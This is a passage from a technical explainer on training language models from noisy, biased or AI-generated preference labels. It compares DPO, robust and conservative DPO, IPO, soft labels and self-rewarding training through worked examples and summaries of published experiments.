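The last column follows from the shrinking lead. Chance variation in an average falls with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a lead half as large takes at least four times as many labels. The increase is larger in this example because labels that split 65 to 35 also vary more than labels that split 80 to 20. Putting the observed share two standard errors above one half takes about 7 clean labels or about 40 noisy ones.

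A smaller gap also makes the policy change less. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the best policy for the clean labels raises the better answer's probability relative to the other's about a million-fold, compared with about 490-fold for the noisy labels. A smaller $\beta$ makes up for some of this, which may be one reason Dubois and colleagues needed a weaker KL penalty for their noisy simulated labels.

No single change of $\beta$ can fully undo the damage, because flips shrink strong preferences more than weak ones. At a 25 percent flip rate, the gap cannot exceed $\log(0.75/0.25)$, or 1.10. A 99 percent preference should give a gap of 4.60 but gives only 1.07. The reward model therefore scores a terrible answer not much lower than a slightly disappointing one. Real labellers probably do less of this damage, because they make fewer mistakes on obvious pairs than on close ones.

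This assumes there are enough labels for the errors to average out. With too few, random flips can still lead to overoptimization, as they did in *AlpacaFarm*.

### A consistent preference for length

Now suppose that people slightly prefer the shorter of two answers. The log-odds that they choose the longer one are −0.4, so they choose it 40 percent of the time. An AI labeller judges the answers as people do, except that it adds 1.0 to the log-odds of the longer one. Its log-odds are therefore +0.6, and it chooses the longer answer 65 percent of the time.

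That is the same 65 percent as in the example with random flips, but here the majority is wrong, so more labels only make the wrong result more certain. With 100 labels, the longer answer comes out ahead more than 99 times in 100. With $\beta$ again at 0.1, human labels would cut the longer answer's probability relative to the shorter one's about 55-fold, whereas the AI labels raise it about 400-fold.

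The labeller's bias towards longer answers reverses the majority preference only on fairly close pairs, where between 50 and 73 percent of people prefer the shorter answer. People often disagree on such pairs, so the labeller's agreement rate may look respectable. But the bias also shifts the labeller's preference towards the longer answer on every other pair of unequal length. In the feature-based reward model, it raises the weight on length for all prompts, whereas random flips mostly shrink the weights without favouring any feature.

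Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025), in *One Goal, Many Challenges*, use a formula that covers both kinds of error. A share $\varepsilon$ of the labels follows some other rule, and the rest follow the true preference $p^*$:

$$p_{\text{obs}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,p^* + \varepsilon\,p_{\text{other}}$$

For the coin flips in *AlpacaFarm*, $\varepsilon$ and $p_{\text{other}}$ are both 0.5. Coin flips can't put the worse answer ahead, however many there are. If the other rule is "choose the longer answer", $p_{\text{other}}$ is 1 for the longer answer. In the length example, applying this rule to about one label in six is enough to reverse the majority.

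Asking an AI labeller the same question several times shows how inconsistent it is, but not whether it is biased. Errors it repeats every time have the same effect as random label noise only if they are unrelated to any feature the reward model or policy can learn.

### Labels that never disagree

Labels can also vary too little. If $y_1$ wins every comparison, $k$ equals $n$ and the target gap $\log\frac{k}{n-k}$ is infinite. DPO's loss is 0.31 at a gap of 1, 0.007 at a gap of 5 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10. It never reaches zero, so further training can always reduce it by widening the gap.

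*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the KL penalty stops working when the target gap is infinite. In DPO, the gap equals $\beta$ times the change in the log-ratio of the two answers' probabilities, so a larger $\beta$ means the policy has to change less to reach a given gap. But if the target is infinite, the policy that minimizes the loss gives the losing answer a probability of zero, whatever the value of $\beta$.

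This can happen even when the true preference isn't unanimous. If 80 percent of people prefer an answer and three of them label the pair, all three choose it 51 percent of the time. With one label per pair, every pair looks unanimous. Similar pairs with the opposite label usually limit the gap. A very consistent AI labeller produces fewer of these, so DPO on its labels may drift further. Random errors partly prevent this, since a 25 percent flip rate caps the gap at 1.10.

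In practice, training stops long before the gap becomes infinite, so $\beta$ still has some influence. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) argues that DPO needs a large $\beta$ to avoid overfitting, but that a large $\beta$ also biases the result. It proposes a chi-squared penalty, which rises more steeply than the KL penalty when an answer becomes far more probable than it was at the start.

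Unanimous labels should do less harm in RLHF with a reward model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that reward models usually underfit such labels, partly because developers regularize the models. The scores therefore stay finite, so the KL penalty can still balance them. This may help explain why Dubois and colleagues, who used PPO, got a better policy from consistent GPT-4 labels than from noisy ones.

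The evidence from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues comes from toy problems without a language model. One problem had three possible answers and one label for each pair, with A beating B and C, and B beating C. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put practically all the probability on A at every setting of the KL penalty. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes the same outcome for reward maximization with no KL penalty, where the policy always gives the highest-scoring answer and people with a minority preference never see the one they wanted.

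### Robust DPO, for a known flip rate

If flips are random and their rate is known, the loss can be corrected for them. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, write $\ell$ for the DPO loss with the label as recorded. With $\ell'$ as the loss with the label reversed, their corrected loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-e)\,\ell - e\,\ell'}{1-2e}$$

At a flip rate of 25 percent, the corrected loss is $1.5\,\ell - 0.5\,\ell'$. We write $a$ for the loss for the correct label and $b$ for the loss for the wrong one. If one of four labels is wrong, the three correct labels contribute $1.5a-0.5b$ each, and the wrong one contributes $1.5b-0.5a$. The total is $4a$, the same as for four correct labels. On average, the correction therefore turns the observed 65 percent back into 80 percent.

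Robust DPO doesn't recover the information lost to random label errors. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that it needs roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels as ordinary DPO needs with clean labels, the same factor as in the table of flip rates. The proof covers a simplified type of policy and assumes that the SFT model's answers vary enough to provide information about every relevant feature.

An older method, conservative DPO, uses $(1-e)\,\ell + e\,\ell'$ instead. Because of the plus sign, this loss pulls every preference towards one half, as if someone had flipped more labels, so the observed 65 percent becomes 57.5 percent. It stops unanimous labels from widening the gap without limit, but it doesn't recover the clean preference.

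Robust DPO has the opposite weakness. When the observed preference exceeds $1-e$, the correction implies a clean preference above 100 percent, and the loss keeps falling however wide the gap gets. Unanimous pairs always meet this condition. Overestimating the flip rate has the same effect on pairs with lopsided but not unanimous labels. If the labels were clean and 80 percent of them favoured one answer, assuming a flip rate of 25 percent would give a corrected preference of 110 percent.

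### IPO, which sets a finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed identity preference optimization (IPO) for labels that never disagree. In place of log-odds, which have no upper limit, IPO maximizes the probability that people prefer the policy's answers, which can't exceed 1. A KL penalty then has something finite to balance. For a dataset of preference pairs, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\left(h_\theta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right], \qquad h_\theta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

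Here $h_\theta$ measures how far training has moved the log-ratio of the two answers. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the target is 5, so the preferred answer's relative probability rises about 150-fold and then stops, compared with only 1.6-fold when $\beta$ is 1. The penalty therefore limits training again, and the method doesn't need the Bradley-Terry assumption.

If a pair has labels in both directions, the best value of $h_\theta$ under IPO is $(2q-1)/(2\beta)$. Random flips at rate $e$ multiply $2q-1$ by $1-2e$ for every pair, whether the preference is strong or weak. A flip rate of 25 percent therefore has the same average effect as doubling $\beta$. Halving $\beta$ would undo that effect, but the extra random variation from the flips would remain.

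*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO's loss controls the ratio between two answers' probabilities, but not how far each probability moves from its starting value. Both could fall by the same large factor without changing the loss.

The following table gives the gap at which each loss is smallest in the three worked cases, with the robust and conservative versions set to a flip rate of 25 percent. A positive number in the length column means the method prefers the longer answer.

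| Loss | Random flips: better answer over worse | Length bias: longer over shorter | Unanimous labels: winner over loser |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.62 | 0.60 | no limit |
| Robust DPO | 1.39 | 1.33 | no limit |
| Conservative DPO | 0.30 | 0.29 | 1.10 |
| IPO | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

With clean human labels, DPO's gap would be 1.39 in the first case and −0.40 in the second. IPO uses a different scale, on which the clean values are 0.30 and −0.10. Every method gets the sign wrong for length, because none has information about which errors favour long answers. Robust DPO has the largest error because it treats the labeller's bias towards length as a true preference that noise has weakened.

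### Soft labels

A soft label records the labeller's probability $\hat q$ that $y_1$ is better, not just which response won. Lee and colleagues trained their reward models on soft labels, and DPO can use the same loss with the policy's implied scores. The target gap between the two scores is $\log\frac{\hat q}{1-\hat q}$, which is finite unless the labeller is completely certain. Bai and colleagues clamped their labeller's probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent, which limited the gap to 0.41.

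Lee and colleagues got such a probability from the ones the AI judge assigned to its next word. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) lists other methods. A developer can ask the judge the same question repeatedly and average the verdicts, or ask it for a numerical score. The Bradley-Terry formula also converts a reward model's scores directly into a probability. All of these methods are cheap compared with paying ten people to judge the same pair.

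A badly calibrated labeller that gives its preferred answer 99 percent in nearly every comparison produces almost the same training signal as one that gives hard labels. Soft labels also carry over any systematic bias. In the length example, a soft label that accurately reflected the labeller's preferences would still give the longer answer 65 percent.

Kim and colleagues add a safety margin to soft labels in a method called DPO-PRO. For each pair, it replaces $\hat q$ with the least favourable probability within a certain distance:

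$$\hat q \pm \sqrt{\rho\,\hat q\,(1-\hat q)}$$

The sign opposes the policy's current preference, and $\rho$ sets the size of the margin. With $\rho$ at 0.1, a soft label of 0.65 drops to 0.50 once the policy favours that answer, so the pair no longer widens the gap. A label of 0.95 drops only to 0.88. A label of exactly 1 doesn't change, so the method offers no protection against hard labels unless the developer softens them first.

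### Tests with random flips

Chowdhury and colleagues tested robust DPO by training GPT-2 Large, a small OpenAI model from 2019, to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier labeled 10,000 pairs, and the researchers flipped 40 percent of the labels at random. The same classifier then scored the trained models' reviews from 0 to 1.

| Method | Clean labels | 40 percent flipped |
|---|---|---|
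| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Robust DPO | | 0.99 |
| Conservative DPO | | 0.83 |
| IPO | | 0.82 |
| PPO | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| PPO, robust reward model | | 0.94 |
| PPO, conservative reward model | | 0.87 |

DPO held up fairly well even though two in five labels were wrong. The task helped, because sentiment is simple to learn and the researchers had removed pairs with nearly equal scores. DPO's score of 0.88 probably means that about one review in eight came out negative, rather than that all of them were slightly less positive, because the scores varied so much between reviews.

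PPO lost more than DPO, although Xiao and colleagues had expected it to lose less because it has a separate reward model. This result comes from one small task, though, and DPO's score fell to 0.72 partway through training before recovering. Robust DPO also had an advantage it wouldn't have with real data, since the researchers knew the flip rate because they had set it themselves.

The second test used the human labels in Anthropic's dialogue data without adding any flips, so the true flip rate was unknown. The researchers tried assumed rates from 10 to 40 percent, and 10 percent worked best. With Llama 2 7B as the policy and GPT-4 as the evaluator, robust DPO improved on the SFT model's win rate by 51.2 percent, ordinary DPO by 45.8 percent and conservative DPO by 39.2 percent. Assuming a low flip rate can therefore help on real human labels, but this doesn't show that 10 percent of those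 labels were random flips. Neither test used labels from an AI judge.

Kim and colleagues used prompts and answers from UltraFeedback, with preference probabilities from a reward model called Eurus 7B. To imitate flipped labels, they mixed each probability with its reverse. At a flip rate of 30 percent, a preference of 90 percent became 66 percent. They trained Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. The table shows how often Eurus scored Phi-3-mini's answers above the preferred answers in the dataset. DrDPO is an earlier robust variant of DPO.

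| Method | No flips | 30 percent | 60 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| DrDPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% |
| DPO-PRO, small margin | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
| DPO-PRO, large margin | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |

The paper reports that DPO-PRO beats the other methods on this measure at all noise levels, but DPO and DrDPO both do better when 30 percent of the labels are flipped. DPO-PRO does lead at 60 percent, though that result is hard to interpret. When more than half of the labels are flipped, most of them favor the worse answer, so a method that learned perfectly from them would learn the wrong preferences. The version with the large margin may have done best there because it learned least. A comparison with the SFT model would help settle this, but the results table doesn't include one.

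The modest loss when 30 percent of labels were flipped fits the formula for random flips. Ordinary DPO dropped by less than two points when Eurus scored the answers, but by almost eight, from 43.8 to 36.2 percent, when GPT-4o-mini judged them.

### Tests with a built-in bias

Afzali and colleagues tested systematic errors by training Llama 2 7B on versions of UltraFeedback in which they had biased 30 or 50 percent of the pairs towards longer answers. To create this bias, they picked pairs with a large difference in length and marked the longer answer as preferred. GPT-4 then compared each policy's answers with those of the SFT model on 150 prompts. These are the results at 30 percent.

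| Method | Win rate against SFT | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.2% | 407 |
| IPO | 45.2% | 372 |
| Conservative DPO | 33.5% | 366 |
| Robust DPO | 57.0% | 450 |
| CNRPO (their method) | 48.9% | 363 |

Robust DPO had the highest win rate and the longest answers, as it did at 50 percent, where the average rose to 472 tokens. The worked example gives a reason to expect longer answers, since the method treats bias as if it were a weakened preference. The higher win rate may have come from Robust DPO learning more about quality as well as length, or GPT-4 may have rewarded the longer answers. The experiment didn't correct for length, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

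To remove a bias, CNRPO first trains the model to show it only when a particular trigger phrase appears in the prompt, using a small extra dataset in which the bias is very common. The main training then checks how strongly the model favors the winning answer when the trigger is present. If the model favors it strongly, the bias could explain the label, so the pair gets less weight. The method requires the developer to know which bias to look for and to have examples of it.

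In a second experiment, the researchers took pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data in which one answer was much more harmful than the other, and marked the harmful one as preferred. A reward model scored the policies' answers for harmfulness, with higher scores meaning more harm. When 5 percent of the labels were wrong in this way, robust DPO scored 3.38, slightly better than ordinary DPO's 3.51. At 15 percent, robust DPO scored 3.96, the worst of the five methods, while DPO scored 3.67 and CNRPO 2.94. A correction for random errors can therefore make results worse when the errors all favor the same kind of answer.

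### A test on an AI judge's own labels

Only one of these experiments used new labels from an AI judge and left them unaltered in one condition. Kim and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to write reward functions for a maternal health programme in which health workers can make a limited number of calls each week. A prompt might ask the model to prioritise young, low-income mothers, and the model answers with a formula that scores mothers to decide who should get a call. GPT-4o-mini wrote candidate formulas and compared the results they produced in simulation. It judged each of 9,500 pairs ten times to give each pair a soft label.

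| Labels | DPO | DrDPO | DPO-PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| As GPT-4o-mini gave them | 55.0% | 40.0% | 35.3% |
| With 30 percent artificial flips | 45.0% | 54.8% | 63.9% |

Ordinary DPO beat both robust methods by a wide margin on the judge's own labels, so the robust methods didn't help with whatever errors those labels contained. Both robust methods did far better after the researchers made the labels worse. Protection against noise can explain a smaller loss, but not a gain of almost 29 points, so much of the difference may be due to chance or to settings that happened to suit one condition.

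GPT-4o-mini was also the evaluator, so the win rates may partly reflect its own taste in formulas and not what health workers want.

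## Does the gain come from the preferences or from a stronger model's answers?

A policy trained on AI labels may beat its SFT model because it learned something from the labels, or because the SFT model had learned from such poor example answers that almost any help from a stronger model would have improved it. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, argue that poor example answers explain nearly all of open models' gains from AI feedback up to that point. In the popular datasets of the time, GPT-3.5 had written many of the example answers, while the stronger GPT-4 supplied the preference labels. A developer might have done just as well by having GPT-4 write the example answers and skipping the preferences.

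### GPT-4 as teacher and as labeller

The researchers took about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. In the two-step procedure, they trained a pre-trained model with SFT on example answers to 10 percent of the prompts, then with DPO on labelled pairs for the other 90 percent. In the simpler procedure, they used only SFT, on answers to all of the prompts. Ten percent seemed enough for SFT because Llama 7B hardly improved when trained on all the examples.

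They repeated this with base models from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families. Either GPT-4 or Claude-v1 labelled the pairs. The same model, with the same prompt, then evaluated each policy by comparing its answers to 805 instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark with DaVinci-003's answers.

When GPT-3.5 wrote the example answers, DPO on the stronger model's labels clearly helped, in some cases by more than 10 points, except for Llama 7B with GPT-4's labels, which gained much less. But SFT on GPT-4's own answers, without any preference training, matched or beat SFT on GPT-3.5's answers followed by DPO for every base model, and the result was similar with Claude. When GPT-4 wrote both the example answers and the labels, adding DPO brought little or no benefit.

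GPT-4 both labelled the preferences and judged the results, which should have favoured DPO. Sharma and colleagues therefore found it surprising that SFT did so well. However, GPT-4 may also score answers higher when they resemble its own, and SFT on GPT-4's answers trains a model to produce such answers. The experiment can't show which bias was larger, since it used one benchmark and no human evaluators.

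### What the pairs could teach

Each preference pair contained one answer from the teacher and one from the SFT policy. The researchers had also tried the usual design, in which both answers come from the policy, but it produced worse models. They chose the mixed pairs so that preference training would perform as well as possible.

That choice makes the most important comparison harder to interpret. When GPT-4 is both teacher and labeller, it compares its own answer with one from a much weaker model and presumably picks its own nearly every time. The label then does little more than identify GPT-4's answer, which SFT already trains on.

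*What Matters in Data for DPO?* gives a mathematical reason to expect similar results from the two methods. Suppose the preferred answers come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones, independently, from $\pi_l$. The policy that minimizes the DPO loss is then

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

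If the reference model wrote all the rejected answers and $\beta$ is 1, then $\pi_l$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ cancel, leaving $\pi_w$, the same distribution that SFT on the preferred answers would train the model toward. Sharma and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05, which makes the exponent 20, so their ideal policy would exaggerate the differences between teacher and student instead of copying the teacher. Three passes through the data probably don't bring the model close to that policy.

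The experiment is therefore good evidence that GPT-4's labels add little when the policy could imitate GPT-4's answers to the same prompts instead. It is weaker evidence about labels that compare two policy answers of similar quality, because those labels contain information that no example answer provides.

### Swapping data between two models

Llama 7B's small gain could have come from uninformative answers in its preference data or from a limit in the model itself. To find out which, the researchers swapped the preference data of Llama 7B and Mistral 7B after both had gone through SFT on GPT-3.5's answers. The table shows win rates after DPO.

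| Model in training | Pairs with Llama 7B's answers | Pairs with Mistral 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Switching datasets changed each model's win rate by 2.6 points, which could be due to chance, since each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The two models' win rates differed by 23.5 points with either dataset. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the result of preference training depends more on the base model than on which model wrote the answers.

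The table doesn't show how much of the 23.5 points came from DPO. Elsewhere, the paper reports that DPO raised Mistral's win rate by 14.4 points. If that refers to the same run, Mistral began DPO with a win rate of about 57 percent, already well above Llama 7B's final win rate. The swap may also have changed less than it seems. If the researchers used their mixed pairs here too, GPT-3.5 wrote one answer in every pair of both datasets.

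### The 100-action example

A toy problem in the same paper shows how imitation can beat preference training even when every label is based on the true reward. A model chooses among 100 actions, numbered from worst to best, which stand for possible answers. A strong teacher mostly chooses actions around 80, and a weak student mostly chooses ones around 40.

For SFT, the student imitates 500,000 of the teacher's actions. For preference training, the student samples 500,000 pairs of its own actions, and the researchers use the true reward to label the pairs and then train a reward model on them. They calculate the best policy for that reward model with the formula that DPO also starts from, setting $\beta$ to 0.1. The formula multiplies the student's starting probability of each action by a factor that increases with the action's reward.

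Preference training improves the student, but SFT earns a higher average reward because it copies a much better model.

Some invented numbers help to explain this. Suppose the student's choices follow a bell curve around action 40 with a standard deviation of 5. A million draws will then include almost nothing above action 64, so no label ever compares action 80 with anything. Suppose also that the reward rises evenly, by 1.0 in total between actions 40 and 80, which is 0.025 per action. For a bell curve and an evenly rising reward, the formula moves the centre of the policy to

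$$40 + \frac{5^2\times 0.025}{0.1} \approx 46$$

Even a perfect reward model would leave the student far below the teacher. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.02 would move the centre to about 71, but the reward model has no labels for actions that high, so its scores there are extrapolated. Training could then push the policy toward actions that the reward model mistakenly scores too high.

Unlike this example, a language model uses the same parameters for every answer, so it can generalize from the answers it is trained on to others. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* contains a theorem that DPO doesn't change the probability of a good answer that never appears in the pairs, but this can hold exactly only if training on one answer doesn't affect the others. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), DPO on pairs where the preferred answer had more bold sections than the rejected one taught a model to use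 far more of them than any preferred answer did.

The toy problem also indicates when preference training should work better than imitating the teacher. If the student sometimes chooses actions above 80, preference labels can identify those actions, and the student can learn to surpass the teacher.

### The PPO test in the conference version

The final NeurIPS 2024 version of the paper keeps the main results and adds a test of PPO. Sharma and colleagues started from a Mistral model after SFT on GPT-3.5's answers and trained a reward model on GPT-4's labels. The reward model correctly predicted 84 percent of held-out labels. Across five settings, PPO changed the win rate by between −0.9 and +3.4 points, while DPO raised it by 14.4 points. SFT on GPT-4's answers beat PPO by roughly 20 points.

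This supports the original finding that a stronger teacher can help more than a stronger labeller, but it is weak evidence about PPO in general. To save compute, the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters, and they suspect that limited compute hurt PPO's results. The best result came from the highest learning rate they tried, so an even higher rate might have worked better. They also didn't run PPO on a model that had learned from GPT-4's answers, so only the DPO experiments test whether preferences improve a model after SFT on strong answers.

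### Why human feedback may be different

Sharma and colleagues don't extend their conclusion to human feedback, because RLHF has repeatedly improved on SFT on human-written answers. They suggest that people find it easier to judge answers than to write them. A contractor may lack the time or knowledge to write a detailed explanation of a tax rule but still recognize a good one. Training on human labels can then make a policy's answers better than the human examples it started from.

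A language model can easily write a detailed answer, and it may even be worse at judging than at writing. In experiments by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 accepted a wrong total for the price of some books, although it calculated the total correctly when asked directly. An AI labeller's preferences therefore add less to its own example answers than a person's preferences add to theirs.

The explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. One test would be to train a model on GPT-4's answers and then on human preferences. If human preferences help mainly because human example answers are poor, they should help less when the model has first been trained on good answers.

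People also have to judge answers reliably as well as easily. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) studied DPO with unreliable comparisons. Training led to overoptimization unless it used a strong KL penalty, which kept the policy from changing enough to correct the faults of its SFT model. Human preferences may therefore improve little on human example answers for tasks where people are poor judges as well as poor writers, such as checking facts in confident prose.

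### Later tests against strong SFT

Later experiments have found cases where preference training adds something that SFT doesn't. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) fixed the total number of training examples and varied the split between SFT and DPO, across more than 1,000 training runs with budgets of up to 20,000 examples. For each task, the data for both stages came from the same kind of source, either people or language models, which avoids comparing human example answers with AI labels.

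With fewer than 1,000 examples, using them all for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) worked best. With more examples, a mix of SFT and preference data worked better, often with preference data making up most of the mix. On summaries, helpfulness and school mathematics, training on 5,000 examples with a quarter for SFT performed as well as training on 20,000 with three quarters for SFT.

The mathematics result addresses the objection most directly, because preferences still helped when GPT-4o produced the data for both stages. Raghavendra and colleagues also found that a label cost less than an answer ($0.0011 versus $0.0023), although Sharma and colleagues had warned that labels could cost more because the labeller has to read two answers.

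DPO did poorly without any SFT. Mathematics results improved by 15 to 20 percent when less than 10 percent of the budget went to SFT before DPO. The pre-trained model often answered with a single word or phrase, and DPO alone didn't reliably teach it to show its steps in the required format.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) used one strong model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, both to write answers for SFT and to score answers for DPO. The policy started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller model from the same family that had already been extensively fine-tuned. For DPO, the policy wrote both answers in each pair. The large model could then give each answer one overall score, rate it on four general qualities, or check it against a list of requirements for that prompt, with programs to check items such as word counts.

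| Further training | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | 78.1 | 82.6 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| SFT on the large model's answers | 69.8 | 73.5 | 81.4 | 32.6 | 33.3 |
| DPO, overall score | 75.2 | 76.1 | 81.5 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| DPO, four qualities | 74.6 | 80.0 | 80.8 | 52.8 | 38.7 |
| DPO, checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 84.4 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

The first three benchmarks test whether answers meet specific requirements. The other two are win rates on general requests, and AlpacaEval's is corrected for length. SFT on the stronger model's answers lowered all five results, perhaps because it undid some of the policy's earlier training. DPO with labels based on an overall score also lowered all five, though Arena-Hard fell only slightly. DPO with checklist labels raised all five. The policy could therefore learn things from the stronger model's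 preferences that it didn't learn from that model's answers, but only when the stronger model judged answers in enough detail.

The result was less clear when training began with the pre-trained version of the same 7B model. SFT on ordinary chat data raised the model's FollowBench score from 56.8 to 68.4, while checklist DPO raised it to 67.5. This fits the view that example answers matter most early in training and that preferences become more useful once the model can write a reasonable answer.

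### When imitation stops helping

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a policy already trained on about 2.3 million example answers by strong reasoning models. The developers then either continued SFT on further answers from Qwen3 32B, a stronger model, or used DPO to make the policy prefer those answers to ones from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B.

| Model | Average of ten benchmarks | AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | IFEval (following instructions) |
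|---|---|---|---|
| After the original SFT | 70.3 | 58.8 | 79.7 |
| More SFT on Qwen3 32B's answers | 64.5 | 52.8 | 76.0 |
| DPO on the same answers paired with weak ones | 72.9 | 66.3 | 75.2 |

More SFT on the preferred answers lowered all ten scores. DPO, which compared those same answers with rejected ones, raised the average but made the model worse at following instructions. The developers suspect that the preferred answers were weaker than those the model had already learned from. DPO also helped the model solve competition problems that it had previously failed even with many attempts, so it did more than make existing good answers more frequent.

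But the developers assumed that the larger model's answer was better instead of having an AI judge choose. The result therefore supports learning from contrasts between answers, without showing that an AI labeller's judgement adds anything.

The benefit also remained after a later stage of reinforcement learning, which used a mixture of checkable tasks and scores from a language model. That stage raised the SFT model's average from 70.1 to 71.9 and the DPO model's from 72.7 to 74.1. These are single runs, so the exact differences are uncertain.

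Other teams have had less success with pairs of this kind. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) paired answers from many combinations of stronger and weaker models. The average change in benchmark scores ranged from −0.1 to +0.8 points across its experiments, and reached +1.5 points when one dataset included answers from more model pairs.

Even with a good dataset, DPO can damage a strong SFT model if the training setup is wrong. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes training a mixture-of-experts model with DPO on Olmo 3's preference data. This kind of model sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. The first attempt scored below the SFT model. A mechanism for spreading work evenly across the subnetworks had changed which one was the top choice for 54 percent of tokens. With that mechanism off, the share fell to 5 percent, and DPO made the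 answers more helpful without harming reasoning.

*Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) offers a way to predict which models can learn directly from preferences. It trained small models on a teacher's correct solutions to math problems, using either SFT or DPO, which contrasted the correct solutions with incorrect ones. DPO matched or beat SFT for most models but barely improved Google's Gemma-2-2B.

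DPO tended to fail in models that assigned low probability to the teacher's correct solutions before training. This resembles the 100-action example, except that here the preference data included the good answers and the policy still couldn't learn them well from comparisons. A round of SFT on such solutions before DPO solved the problem for these models. For models that already assigned the teacher's solutions fairly high probability, the extra round raised or lowered accuracy by at most three points.

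## How strong must the AI labeller be?

Most AI labellers in the experiments so far were more capable than the policy learning from them. PaLM 2 XS was an exception, since policies of the same size improved when trained using its labels or direct scores. If a labeller can generally be as weak as the policy, or weaker, developers don't need a better model to provide feedback, and even the best model available could improve by training on its own judgements.

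### When judging is easier than answering

A labeller only has to rank two existing answers, not write a good one itself. Many people who couldn't write a good speech can tell which of two speeches is better. Training can also average out the labeller's random errors over many pairs.

If a policy has a 30 percent chance of solving each mathematics problem in a set and writes two answers to each, 42 percent of the pairs will contain one right and one wrong answer. A labeller that picks the right answer in 65 percent of those pairs gives a useful signal, even if it could solve only 30 percent of the problems itself. But if the policy's chance of success is 1 percent, only 2 percent of the pairs will contain one right and one wrong answer, so even a perfect labeller would give little signal about correctness.

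Judging an answer is no easier than writing one when the labeller has to redo the work to find a mistake, as in a long calculation. Judging also fails when the labeller makes the same factual error in both tasks. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia in 90 percent of its answers and Canberra in the rest, it will probably also prefer Sydney when judging, so training it on its own labels would remove the correct answers.

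### Self-rewarding training, round by round

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had one model write answers, judge them and train on the results. They started with Meta's Llama 2 70B and trained it with SFT on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to judge an answer. To make the judging examples, they had a model write assessments and kept those whose scores agreed with human rankings. The resulting model, M1, could both write and judge answers.

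In each round, a separate, fixed model writes new prompts, and the current model writes four answers to each. The current model then scores each of its answers out of 5, adding a point for each of five qualities such as relevance and clarity. It scores every answer three times and averages the results. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a preference pair, unless they tie, and the model trains on the pairs with DPO. Training M1 on 3,964 of its own pairs produced M2, and training M2 on 6,942 of its own pairs produced M3.

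| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average answer length in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Agreement with human rankings, as a judge | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| MT-bench: mathematics, code and reasoning (out of 10) | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| MT-bench: other subjects (out of 10) | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
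| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 57.5% | 54.5% | 53.1% |

GPT-4 preferred each model to the one before it. M3 beat M2 in 47.7 percent of direct comparisons, lost 12.5 percent and tied the rest. But answers more than doubled in length between M1 and M3, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the gain. The researchers also judged answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and later models beat the SFT model by larger margins. This gives the trend some support, but the sample is small and the researchers may also have favoured longer answers.

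Scores fell on the two tests in the table that have fixed correct answers. Yuan and colleagues describe performance on such benchmarks as roughly maintained, and some of the drops are small enough to be chance. When they sorted the general prompts by subject, they found no improvement on mathematics and logical reasoning. They suggest that this training mainly helps a model use its existing knowledge better.

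The model's judging also improved, which made the paper well known, because a better judge could supply better labels for the next round. However, most of that skill came from people. The judging examples based on human rankings had raised agreement from 65.1 to 78.7 percent before any self-training, and the two rounds added only 3 points. The wording of the judging prompt mattered even more. When the researchers described the five scores as quality levels to choose between, instead of points to add up, the SFT model's agreement was 26.6 percent. (A coin flip would get 50, so the other prompt probably produced many ties that counted as errors.)

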